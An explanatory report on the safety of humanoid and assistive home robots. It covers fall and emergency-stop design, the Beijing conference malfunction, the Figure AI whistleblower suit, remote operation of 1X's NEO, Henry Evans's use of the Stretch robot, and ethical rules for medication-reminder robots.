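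Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller argue that a humanoid in mid-stride may have to plan and carry out further movements before it can stand still, such as recoiling or throwing out an arm for balance, and these may hit somebody. A robot that takes a long step to avoid falling could step on the user's foot, but if the standard forbids that step, the robot falls. They conclude that makers can't eliminate the hazard of instability, only reduce the risk and judge what remains. They want standards for particular places of use to specify which movements are acceptable.

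They also object to measuring balance in dangerous failures per hour, the unit used to define performance levels. Like the carrier that misjudges whether its passenger is seated, a humanoid can fail even when all its parts work. How often it falls depends on its task and the floor.

A rate per hour is a poor unit for measuring falls. In an invented example, a robot takes 500 steps a day in a home. It falls once in a million steps on dry floors and once in a thousand on wet tiles. If ten of its daily steps are on wet bathroom tiles, it falls about once every 95 days, and those ten steps cause 95 per cent of the falls. In a home where it never enters a wet bathroom, the same robot falls once in five and a half years. No single hourly rate describes both homes, and better electronics would not change either figure.

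Prather and Keller prefer to measure how often a robot succeeds at specified tasks. Developers of self-driving cars do the same to find dangerous behaviour in systems that haven't malfunctioned. The proposed tests include pushing a standing robot, making it walk over uneven ground, and knocking it over to measure the impact and see whether it reaches a safe pose. Prather and Keller concede that nobody could test every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that nobody has proved that a robot that passes will do well in real work. But a maker could at least publish a fall rate on wet tiles, which would be more useful than a performance level to a buyer with a walk-in shower.

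### Keeping a distance

In one of the study group's examples, the robot would stand almost still, with both feet on the ground, whenever a person enters a zone around it. The zone's radius could equal the robot's height, with its shape adjusted for the robot's speed. The robot should also stand so that it falls away from the person if it loses power.

For the average humanoid, the fall zone covers about 8 square metres, most of a small bedroom. An assistive robot has to work with the user inside this zone, because it can't hand over a cup or pull up a blanket from its edge, 1.63 metres away. Falling away from the user helps if the space behind the robot is empty, but a carer may be standing there. If the robot is holding the user's arm as she gets out of bed, it will pull on her whichever way it falls, unless it lets go first, which may make her fall. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids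 to do this kind of lifting, and note that it goes beyond the current standard for robots that work alongside people.

### Five designs that reduce the danger

If the robot has to be close to people, its design must make a stop less dangerous. The options differ mainly in how much of the robot still has to work during a stop.

| Design | What must still work | If the balance software is at fault | Basis for the claim |
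|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling before the power goes off | Battery, leg motors, tilt sensors and balance software for a few seconds | The robot may topple on the way down | Mechanics |
| Folding inward | Enough joints to steer the collapse | It works only if separate software steers the fold | A company founder's description |
| Wheeled base | Wheel brakes | The base stays upright | Mechanics and robots in development |
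| Low weight | Nothing | The robot falls, but with less energy | Mechanics |
| Stopping the arms and steps but continuing to balance | Nearly everything in the legs | The stop fails | The study group's illustration |

A kneeling robot rests on its shins as well as its feet. If that gives it a base 45 centimetres long and lowers its centre of gravity to 50 centimetres, it can lean about 24 degrees before it tips, compared with 9 degrees when standing. Someone can then cut the power with little risk. Kneeling down might take two seconds, longer than a fall, so the robot has to start while it is still balanced. It also needs clear floor, which it won't have on a staircase or when the user's feet are in front of it.

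Neura Robotics, a German company, says its two-legged 4NE1 limits the area of a fall by collapsing onto itself. In a 2026 report by John Keilman of the Wall Street Journal, carried by Mint, founder David Reger says the 80-kilogram robot first tries to recover if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it can't, it goes down "like an imploding building". If the collapsed robot stays within half a metre of its feet, it covers less than a tenth of the area that a toppling robot of average height could reach. But this is the company's own description, and Keilman gives no test results. Folding inward doesn't protect a child sitting at the robot's feet, and an arm stretched out to hand over a cup will land outside the half-metre.

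A wheeled base avoids the problem if it stands securely without power. Some robots balance on two wheels and fall just as a walking robot does. A low centre of gravity makes a robot much less likely to tip. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robot, which its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says "will not fall", though a door sill or a ramp could still tip any such machine. If the front wheels are 25 centimetres ahead of the centre of gravity and the centre is 40 centimetres up, the robot can brake at about 6 metres per second squared before it tips forward. If the centre is 90 centimetres up, the limit is 2.7. A robot on wheels can't climb stairs, but a person in a powered wheelchair probably lives without them.

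Low weight and soft surfaces can't fail at the wrong moment. Prather and Keller name only two makers, 1X and Clone, whose robots don't have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. They also mention airbags and, for hazardous areas, overhead gantries. In homes that already have a ceiling hoist, the hoist could perhaps hold a robot up in the same way, at least beside the bed. But a 70-kilogram person can pull over a 30-kilogram robot by leaning on it, so light robots suit fetching and carrying better than lifting.

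The last design in the table, a stop that leaves balance control running, would prevent a fall in the most common emergencies. If the robot is about to pour tea on somebody or has grasped the wrong arm, its legs are working normally and should keep working. However, the robot has to kneel or sit before its battery runs out, and this stop depends on more parts than the other designs. Sárosi identifies fault-tolerant control, which helps a robot cope with broken hardware and falls, as a current research trend. A robot that can stay upright with one dead motor would make this stop more dependable, but would still rely on the software that calculates how to balance.

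### The robot that staff held down in Beijing

Somebody must also be able to cut the power to a humanoid. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, held from 19 to 23 August 2026, a humanoid reportedly lost its remote-control connection during a demonstration, fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. Engineers tried to restrain it and appeared to struggle to switch it off.

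Other reports agree on most of this. Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, from a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that staff had to hold the robot down by hand instead of using a remote shutdown or an emergency cut-off. Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, also writes that they had to pin it down to turn it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently.

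News reports support the story that staff restrained the robot, but the claim that they had no other way to switch it off is less well supported. The accounts appear to rest largely on short videos, which RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) credits to the Chinese portal Cnwest. NDTV, Pulse Nigeria and Báo Lâm Đồng don't name the maker or quote anyone who operated the robot. The robot may have had a stop button that nobody could reach past the moving limbs, one that didn't work, or none at all. The lost connection also doesn't fully explain the fall, because a robot that balances with its own onboard software shouldn't fall just because the remote control signal is lost.

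Bhargava wants home robots to have a hardware emergency stop that cuts power to movement without relying on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. This would have been right for the robot in Beijing, which was already on the floor. Cutting power could no longer make it fall, and a balanced stop would have been useless. For a standing robot, the same switch starts the fall calculated earlier. Her demand that the stop work without a network is sound in both cases.

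One button can cover both situations if the robot's response depends on its posture. When someone presses it, the arms lose power at once. An upright robot then puts both feet down and kneels, and an independent circuit cuts the remaining power once the robot is kneeling or after three seconds, whichever comes first. If the circuit's tilt sensor detects that the robot is already lying down, the circuit cuts all power immediately. This is in effect a category 1 stop, a type of emergency stop that designers already use. It also means a frightened user doesn't have to choose between two buttons.

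The three-second limit is for cases where the balance controller is faulty. If the software makes an upright robot stagger or kick, the same software may also fail to make it kneel, and the circuit eventually has to cut the power and let it fall. Three seconds is a compromise, since a shorter limit would drop some robots that were about to kneel successfully, and a longer one would keep a kicking robot powered for longer. A second, simpler balance program on a separate computer could make a successful kneel more likely. Keilman reports that the chip company Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe, but the legs still have to carry out the stop.

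The stop button shouldn't be only on the robot's body, because anyone reaching for it is standing where the robot may fall. In Beijing, that person would also have had to reach between the robot's limbs. A user in bed needs a bedside switch, and the robot must kneel rather than go limp if it loses its connection to that switch.

### A standard for factories, due in 2028

The standards committee that includes Carole Franklin's group is working on ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots of this kind on legs or wheels. In June 2026, it was a committee draft, and members were still commenting on it. Keilman reports that the experts expect to publish it by mid-2028.

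Even then it won't apply to homes. ISO limits the standard to industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots that people wear or ride, and robots that travel only under an operator's control. A note refers makers of robots for non-industrial settings to standards such as ISO 13482.

Prather and Keller point out that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 requires makers to minimise instability such as overturning or falling, but refers to wheelchair standards for the details. Those standards don't cover machines that balance themselves or move their feet. The draft second edition's clause on stability control may improve this somewhat. The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, doesn't exclude legged robots, but it covers tipping only when caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

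The maker of a home humanoid has no agreed limit on how often the robot may fall, how hard it may land on a person, or how long it may take to reach a safe state. It must still meet the laws that apply to its product, including the European emergency-stop rule if the robot counts as machinery. Prather and Keller observe that, without specific standards, each maker bears the whole burden of proving that its robot is safe enough. A maker could use the factory standard as a guide, but would have to allow for pets, people without training, and users who can't move out of the way.

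Many humanoids will be sold before 2028. China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97 per cent of the world total, according to an industry report presented at the Beijing conference and cited in *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026). If shipments stayed at that level, Chinese makers would ship another 160,000 by mid-2028. It is unknown how many would go to homes.

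Injuries so far seem to be rare. Makers told Keilman that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, though he also mentions one that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. But makers aren't neutral, and some of the robots work where they can't reach anyone. Those of the American company Agility, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, told Keilman that people should keep the risks in perspective, since his robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. That is a fair point about his robots, but a two-legged machine can hurt someone by falling, even if its grip is gentle.

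### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, has made much more serious claims in court. Figure AI is a prominent Californian company that wants to put its humanoids in homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel sued it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that the company fired him for warning its executives about the robots.

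Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that when he arrived in 2024, the company had no formal safety procedures, system for reporting incidents or process for assessing the robots' risks. He claims that in impact tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a 6-millimetre-deep gash in its steel door.

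Accounts of the emergency-stop allegation differ slightly. According to Gizmodo, Gruendel tried to have an emergency stop button added to protect employees near the robots, and the company at first cooperated but then more or less abandoned the effort. In the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the allegation concerns the removal of an emergency-stop certification. Both include the claim that the company dropped another safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

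Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that he received a raise and a favourable review in July, and that the company fired him on 2 September, citing a "change in business direction". If it did, it will have to explain why it later gave a different reason. In Figure's favour, Gruendel wrote publicly in June 2025 that its approach to product development put safety first, although the specific achievement he praised was a battery.

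No court appears to have ruled on Gruendel's claims by early October 2026, and the two sides do not appear to have settled. Gruendel is seeking a jury trial and economic, compensatory and punitive damages (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). His lawyer expects the case to reveal the risks of rushing such robots to market, and it may do so through the documents and test results that the two sides have to exchange. But the suit is about a dismissal, and a jury could decide why the company fired Gruendel without deciding how dangerous its robots were.

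The alleged forces, if accurate, come from the robot's own movements, not from a fall, so a lighter robot or a kneeling stop would do little to reduce them. An emergency stop would also come too late to prevent the first blow, as it would with a feeding arm, so only limits on the arm's speed and force can protect against it. Prather and Keller note that the existing limits for contact between robots and people apply to single arms, and that nobody yet knows what the limits should be for a humanoid.

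## Home robots steered by a person somewhere else

NEO is a padded humanoid home robot made by the Californian company 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It does simple chores by itself, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can steer it through harder ones. 1X sells NEO as a general household robot, not as an aid for disabled people, but many users of assistive robots need help with the same fetching, carrying and tidying.

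### How a remote session runs

According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default, and the owner can schedule an expert for a chore it doesn't know. 1X calls this Expert Mode. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert works in the United States and can connect only after the owner books a time and then gives permission with a voice command or on the phone. While the expert is connected, the rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour. The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about the eye level of a standing adult.

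The owner decides whether the robot acts at all, and one approval covers the whole visit. The operator, not the user, is in the loop at every step and makes most of the later decisions, such as which cup to pick up, how fast to move and when to approach somebody.

Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with the app and a headset. A woman who buys the robot for her father could drive it into his bedroom from her office. Someone in the home should have to approve her connection, just as the owner has to approve the expert's.

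The coloured rings help only people who can see them and know what they mean. A visitor probably doesn't know, and a user lying in bed may be facing the wall. A spoken announcement at the start of the session, and again whenever the robot enters a room, would reach more people.

### No-go zones and blurred faces

1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that its NEO robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that NEO can't clean a forbidden bathroom even when it works without an operator. The second limit matters more to disabled users, who often need the most help in the bedroom and bathroom. A better setting would keep the operator out of a room but let the robot's own software work there, once the software is good enough.

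Blurring can also make a session less safe. An operator who hands a cup to an old woman has to see whether her hand is open and whether she is coughing, and blurring her image hides signs that the operator should wait. The woman should be able to switch off the blurring for one task, or the software could replace her image with a moving outline that still shows her hands and posture.

Reports differ on whether owners can refuse to share data. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the first buyers must sign a contract that lets employees look through the cameras and control the robot. It quotes 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's promise that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO and that the company doesn't sell their data or build profiles of them.

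Both accounts may be right, because an opt-out can cover what 1X does with recordings afterwards, even though a live session can't work without video. An owner who refuses all sessions gets only the chores that NEO can do alone. Refusing therefore leaves the most chores undone while the robot can do little by itself, especially for people who have nobody else to do them.

### What NEO does without an operator

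1X opened orders for its NEO home robot on 28 October 2025. The Wall Street Journal published Joanna Stern's test of the robot the same week, and Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes it. The company's claims in the table come from its product page and its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025).

| Subject | What 1X states | What reporters observed |
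|---|---|---|
| Work without an operator | From the first day, NEO opens doors, fetches items and turns off lights | It did no task by itself in Stern's test |
| Fetching | A basic skill | It took over a minute to bring water from the fridge, with an operator |
| Laundry | The owner orders it with a click or a spoken command | It took two minutes to fold a shirt, with an operator |
| Stability | "The safest" humanoid on earth | It nearly fell while closing a dishwasher |

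The test took place at 1X's headquarters, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, so it can't show how well remote control works over an ordinary home connection. 1X's own videos show NEO carrying a mug to the kitchen and watering a plant unaided, but they don't show how often it fails. NEO probably can't handle a task longer than 30 seconds on its own, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

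Børnich says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania reports that 1X will block cooking at first. These limits make sense for a robot whose operator reacts late.

Newer hands with touch sensors have improved the hardware, but Vargas (2026) judges in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Børnich has promised that NEO will do most tasks autonomously by the end of 2026, but concedes that the quality won't be great at first.

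As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that a customer has received a NEO. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its Californian factory. The first robots were going to the company's laboratory and to internal home tests, with customer shipments planned for later in the year. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, published in July, Mielnik (2026) still expected the first American homes to get theirs at the end of 2026. Customers elsewhere will wait until at least 2027.

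No deliveries of NEO have been confirmed, so there is no record from customers' homes of how often it hurts somebody or breaks something. The best-documented mishap is the near fall at the dishwasher, which happened while a human operator was in control.

### What the operator protects, and whom

A remote operator can tell a pill from a mint, notice that a drawer is stuck, and try again more gently. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) argues that 1X should make remote operation its main product. He had never seen a humanoid finish a whole household chore, and he thinks operators could provide useful help long before the software can. He suggests hotels and eldercare facilities as well as homes, and wants 1X to be open about when a person is in control. On privacy, he cites the robotics entrepreneur Kyle Vogt, who notes that people accepted Airbnb and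 Uber despite similar worries.

That comparison is weak for eldercare because a traveller can choose another taxi, but a resident can't easily avoid the facility's robot. As the robot's owner, the facility would also be the one approving each session. If the robot enters a resident's room or touches them, the resident should be the one to approve it.

The user depends on an operator whom 1X selects, pays and instructs. Even if the operator is conscientious, the company's interests may differ from the user's. Every session helps train 1X's software, so the company benefits from varied tasks and long recordings, while the user may want a short visit. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people felt far less in control of a robot that a remote operator steered than of one they steered themselves.

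### How far a hand moves during the delay

The operator sees the past. The camera image takes time to arrive, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. 1X doesn't appear to have published a figure for the delay, so this example assumes 0.15 seconds for the image, 0.05 seconds for the command and 0.7 seconds for an alert operator's reaction. A hand that reaches for a cup at 0.5 metres per second travels

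distance = speed × (image delay + reaction time + command delay) = 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.7 + 0.05) = 0.45 metres

before it begins to brake. The network accounts for 10 centimetres of that. On a poor connection, with a total network delay of 1 second, the distance nearly doubles.

| Movement | Network delay alone (0.2 s) | With the operator's reaction (0.9 s) | On a poor connection (1.7 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
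| Hand near a face, 0.1 m/s | 2 cm | 9 cm | 17 cm |
| Hand reaching for a cup, 0.5 m/s | 10 cm | 45 cm | 85 cm |
| Walking, 1.4 m/s | 28 cm | 1.26 m | 2.38 m |

NEO's walking speed comes from its product page, which also lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second. At that speed, a hand would travel 1.6 metres during a 0.2-second delay. This is further than the arm can reach, so the operator would see the start of a full swing only after it had ended.

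The robot can compensate for a slow connection by measuring the delay and limiting its own speed:

highest speed = permitted distance ÷ total delay.

If the robot's hand may travel no more than 5 centimetres after something goes wrong near a person, its speed limit is about 5.6 centimetres per second on the good connection and 2.9 on the poor one.

Protection from a sudden blow has to work inside the robot, because a sensor in the hand can stop the arm before the operator sees any change in the video. NEO has a padded body and light tendon drives, and 1X says that its onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without relying heavily on the cloud.

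### When the link drops

European law will require remotely driven machines to stop when they lose the control signal. A humanoid should stop its arms but keep balancing on its legs, so that losing its operator never makes it fall. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected, though nobody seems to have confirmed the cause.

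If the robot expects 20 signals a second, it could treat the link as lost after missing five in a row, which takes a quarter of a second. It should then stop its arms smoothly, keep its grip, put both feet down and announce that it has lost contact. What it should do next depends on the task.

| What the robot is doing | If the link stays down |
|---|---|
| Carrying laundry | Put the load down, move out of the way and kneel |
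| Holding out a cup | Wait for the user to take it, then set it on the nearest clear surface if they don't |
| Standing in a doorway | Clear the doorway before kneeling |
| Steadying someone who is getting up | Keep giving support until the person sits or a carer takes over |

When a lost connection returns, the robot shouldn't resume the last command, because a child may have walked up to it in the meantime. The operator needs a current picture and has to give a new command. After a long break, someone in the home should also approve the session again.

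Every response in the table needs software that works without the operator. An operator should therefore start only tasks that the robot can end safely by itself. Under this rule, NEO could carry a basket of laundry, since putting the basket down is simple, but it could not help someone out of a chair until it can finish the lift alone.

### Who may stop whom

Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it, and fewer people should be able to start it again. A needless stop usually wastes a minute, but someone can be injured if the robot isn't stopped when it should be.

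| Person | Stop the movement | End the remote session | Let the robot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner who lives elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Only if someone in the home agrees |
| Another adult in the household | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the user has stopped it |
| Visitor or child | Yes | No, but a stop pauses it | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Only after their own stop |

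The user comes first because the robot works on or near their body. Other adults in the home need the right to end a session because the cameras film them too, even though only the owner agreed to it. The operator must never be able to undo a stop that came from the home, because they see a picture that is a fraction of a second old and partly blurred, and can't reliably tell from it why someone pressed the stop button.

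Giving everyone a stop switch means an impatient relative could keep halting the robot to get their own way, and the user's right to restart it only partly prevents this. The stop must also be safe to press at any moment. If a visitor could make the robot drop the arm of someone it is supporting, designers should change what the stop does rather than take the switch away from the visitor.

### Voice, app or switch

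A spoken "stop" is quick and needs no free hand, so it works well as an ordinary stop. But as with feeding robots, noise or a cough can prevent it from working. If speech recognition catches the word 98 times out of 100, the robot misses one emergency command in 50.

Stopping a robot through an app is too slow in an emergency, as with exoskeletons, and a visitor doesn't have the app. The app also tends to fail at the same time as the robot. A failed router can disconnect the phone, and an intruder who has taken over the owner's account can use the same app.

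A person can use a physical switch without an account, a shared language or an explanation, and the switch can stay pressed until someone resets it. It should have its own radio link to the robot, and the robot should respond to a lost signal as it would to a press. The home needs one switch where the user spends most of the day, another by the bed and a third near the door. For a user who can't press a button, the first should have a socket that fits their head or chin switch. On a standing humanoid, the switch has to trigger a controlled stop, for the reasons given in the section on falls.

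1X's list of NEO's specifications doesn't mention a stop switch. The company plans to enter other markets in 2027, the year the Machinery Regulation takes effect. If European authorities treat NEO as machinery rather than a household appliance, voice and app controls alone are unlikely to satisfy the emergency-stop clause.

### When the user is the operator

Henry Evans, a Californian who lost the use of his limbs and his speech after a brain-stem stroke in 2002, steers a robot in his own home. He can turn and nod his head and press a mouse button with his left thumb. His robot, Hello Robot's Stretch, has a wheeled base, a vertical mast and a single telescoping arm. *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023) describes an earlier version whose arm extends 50 centimetres and rises to 110 centimetres. Evans wrote in Hello Robot's *People Stories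 / Henry and Jane* that before he had the robot, he had to bother his carers even to scratch an itch.

In *Summer Research on In-Home Use by Henry Evans*, Nguyen, an occupational therapist, describes living for two weeks with Evans and his wife Jane, during which he used the robot to feed himself and give Jane a rose. For a second two-week stay, the team added wide-angle cameras to the robot's head and gripper, and Evans worked on tasks he could do without Jane's help, such as printing a poem for her. In *Robots for Humanity*, Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report three later one-week sessions with a newer model, during which they revised the controls based on his feedback. He used it for personal care, chores and social activities.

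*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed figures, from a separate seven-day trial in August 2023. Evans wore a motion sensor on a chin strap, which he had suggested because it stays in place during spasms. He moved the robot by nodding and turning his head, and used patterns of thumb clicks to switch between driving, the arm and the wrist. The robot stood still while his head was within 10 degrees of its starting position. In a further mode, "idle", his head movements had no effect on the robot.

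He completed 17 set tasks, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or the room. Every day he moved a blanket off his legs, wiped his face with a tissue and threw the tissue away. His time for this fell by 7 minutes 46 seconds (47 per cent) over the week, from about 16 and a half minutes to under 9. Scratching an itch took 40 per cent less time by the end, but still a little over 5 minutes.

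Software that lined up the gripper with an object helped even more. Evans still controlled the arm's forward reach, and the software assisted less when its estimate of his target was uncertain. Fetching a can from about 3 metres away took him roughly 11 minutes without this help and a little over 3 minutes with it. Clearing away two cups took almost the same time either way, but without help he knocked one over. He agreed or strongly agreed that he felt in control with the help switched on. The team tested only three tasks, once each way, so the size of the time savings is uncertain.

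Evans operated the robot himself, but it still made movements he didn't intend. It moved when he had a spasm, and when he looked around the room without first choosing idle mode. The sensor's readings sometimes drifted, which he could discover only when the robot moved. He learned to switch to idle at once, and from the fourth day he needed no resets. But idle mode is an ordinary stop, and it depends on his being able to use one thumb. Padmanabha's team proposes that software recognise abrupt head movements and switch to idle automatically, and that the robot slow down near the body.

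For some tasks, such as removing a towel in another place, Evans couldn't see the robot and relied on its cameras. He found this no harder, because he steers by turning his head, which makes it difficult to watch the robot directly. For work near his face, he preferred to have no screen in the way. In a test by Park and colleagues, he used a robot in Georgia to feed yoghurt to a non-disabled person while he was at home in California. The robot's video failed, but he finished the job using the view from a separate telepresence robot. A remote session near a person should always have a second camera that is separate from the robot's own.

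Evans's results may not carry over to other people. He had years of practice, including 22 and a half hours with an earlier robot during one week in 2016, according to *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018). The researchers also lived in his house during the 2023 trial. But other users are starting to follow. Hello Robot's *People Stories / Keith* describes a disabled man who looked into humanoids before buying a Stretch, which he controls by voice.

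NEO's operator fetched a drink in little more than a minute, while Evans needed at least three. But Evans decided which way the arm came towards him, and his robot didn't need anyone to watch his home through a camera. His main complaint at the end of the week was that the head-worn control offered too few automatic routines. He suggested programming them on a screen and starting them with his head or by voice. He said he would definitely use the robot instead of a carer to scratch itches.

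## When a robot may act on a spoken order or override a refusal

Designers have to settle in advance when a robot may act on what somebody tells it, when it must ask first, and when it may go against the user's wishes. An emergency stop can halt an arm that is moving the wrong way, but a robot that moves safely can still cause harm through what it decides to do. The stop can't recall an email the robot has already sent to someone's doctor, or help a woman who finds out an hour later that the robot has parked her walking frame in the hall.

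### A robot that reminds people to take their medicine

If a patient refuses to take a pill after a robot's reminder, the robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or tell a carer. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed a rule for this choice and programmed it into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can bring the medicine, talk to the patient and send emails. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they write that they know of no earlier robot that chose its actions by an ethical principle. Nao can override only the patient's wish to be left alone, and it doesn't force anyone to take a pill.

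The robot weighs three duties: to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties because each one holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson score every action on each duty, with positive scores for fulfilling it and negative scores for violating it. The scores run from −2 to +2 for benefit and from −1 to +1 for autonomy and for preventing harm.

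Somebody still has to decide which duty wins. The Andersons left this to ethicists, but asked them for verdicts on particular cases instead of a general formula. A program called GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson built for this purpose, takes cases on which ethicists agree and looks for a rule, as general as possible, that reproduces all their verdicts. To compare telling a carer with accepting the refusal, it subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for telling. Under the resulting rule, the robot should tell a carer if at least one of these conditions holds:

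- the harm difference is 1 or more
- the benefit difference is 3 or more
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1

The last condition matters when a report hardly intrudes on the patient, for instance because she has asked for it. The learning happens while engineers design the software, so the robot's ethics don't change on the ward.

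### Three refusals

The medicines and scores in this table are invented. Each set of three numbers gives harm, benefit and autonomy in that order.

| Refused medicine | Telling a carer | Accepting the refusal | Difference | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream for itchy skin | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accepts |
| Drug that greatly eases stiffness | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 | Tells a carer |
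| Heart drug that is dangerous to miss | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | +2, 0, −2 | Tells a carer |

For the skin cream, the benefit difference of 2 is less than 3, and the autonomy difference of −2 rules out the last condition, so the robot accepts the refusal. Simply adding the differences would not distinguish the cream from the heart drug, since both total 0. The robot treats them differently because the ethicists' verdicts made a point of harm count for more than a point of benefit.

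The scores also change during the day. An overseer, typically a doctor, tells the robot when the medicine is due, the maximum harm that missing it could do and how long that harm takes to develop, and gives similar figures for the benefit. Suppose the heart drug is due at 8:00 and the doctor enters a maximum harm of 1 after six hours. If the robot raises the harm score evenly and rounds it to the nearest whole number, the score reaches 1 at 11:00, and the robot then tells the carer. If the doctor had entered twelve hours, the robot would have waited until 14:00. Nao reports by email, so somebody also has to read the message in time. If nobody answers, the robot should try another person.

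The robot can repeat a reminder before it reports anyone. The Andersons illustrate this with an imaginary day in an assisted-living home. A resident in the middle of a conversation says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts that. It reminds him again when he would soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, but he ignores it. The robot then explains why it can't accept another delay. When he still doesn't answer, it goes to find a nurse.

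### Who sets the scores

One objection is that someone has to choose the robot's ethics. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, reply that people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us. The Andersons also argue that disputed cases get most of the attention, which hides how often ethicists agree, and that a machine shouldn't decide by itself where ethicists disagree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons add that the people who designed and built a robot are to blame for its unethical behaviour.

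The "Ethical Turing Test" used to check GenEth's rules compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's in the same dilemmas. A good match shows that the rules reproduce what ethicists think, but patients might still disagree with both the machine and the ethicists.

These replies support the rule better than they support the numbers that go into it. A doctor can estimate what a missed dose does to the heart, but the patient knows how bad the dizziness from the drug is. Once the doctor's figures put the harm difference at 1, the patient's objection no longer counts, because that condition doesn't include autonomy.

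Researchers also differ on how much reporting a refusal intrudes on a person's autonomy. In a worked example, the Andersons deduct one point of autonomy for telling an overseer about a refusal. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) deduct two points for notifying someone, one for a warning and none for a reminder. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) counts telling a care worker the same as disobeying the resident. People can tune that robot's character, so a resident could make it lean towards obedience, but a care home could just as easily make it lean the other way.

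All these scores reduce autonomy to one number. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) distinguishes four overlapping parts of autonomy: independence, choice, control and identity. A reminder may support a forgetful man's independence while reducing his control over his morning, and a single score can't show both effects.

Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only within limits that people set beforehand. For medicine, the doctor could enter the medical facts, while the patient decides how many reminders she wants and which missed doses justify a call. The same division would help with another case in this debate, a resident who orders a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons would ask for a doctor's input there too, but adults at home often drink more than their doctors advise without needing permission.

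### Consent to being reported

A competent adult may refuse treatment, and she keeps that right if a robot reports her refusal to a carer. But the report reveals something about her health and exposes her to persuasion. Staff in a care home normally keep track of refused doses anyway, so the robot adds little there. In her own home, nobody used to watch her take her pills, so a robot that reports to her doctor or son introduces a new kind of monitoring.

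She can agree to reports in advance, but her agreement should specify the medicine, the person who gets the message and the delay before the robot sends it. If a general agreement raises the autonomy difference to 0, the last condition of the Andersons' rule allows the robot to report even a missed vitamin pill. She should also be able to withdraw her agreement. The robot should tell her before it reports, as it does in the Andersons' imaginary home, so that she has a last chance to take the pill or say that she already has.

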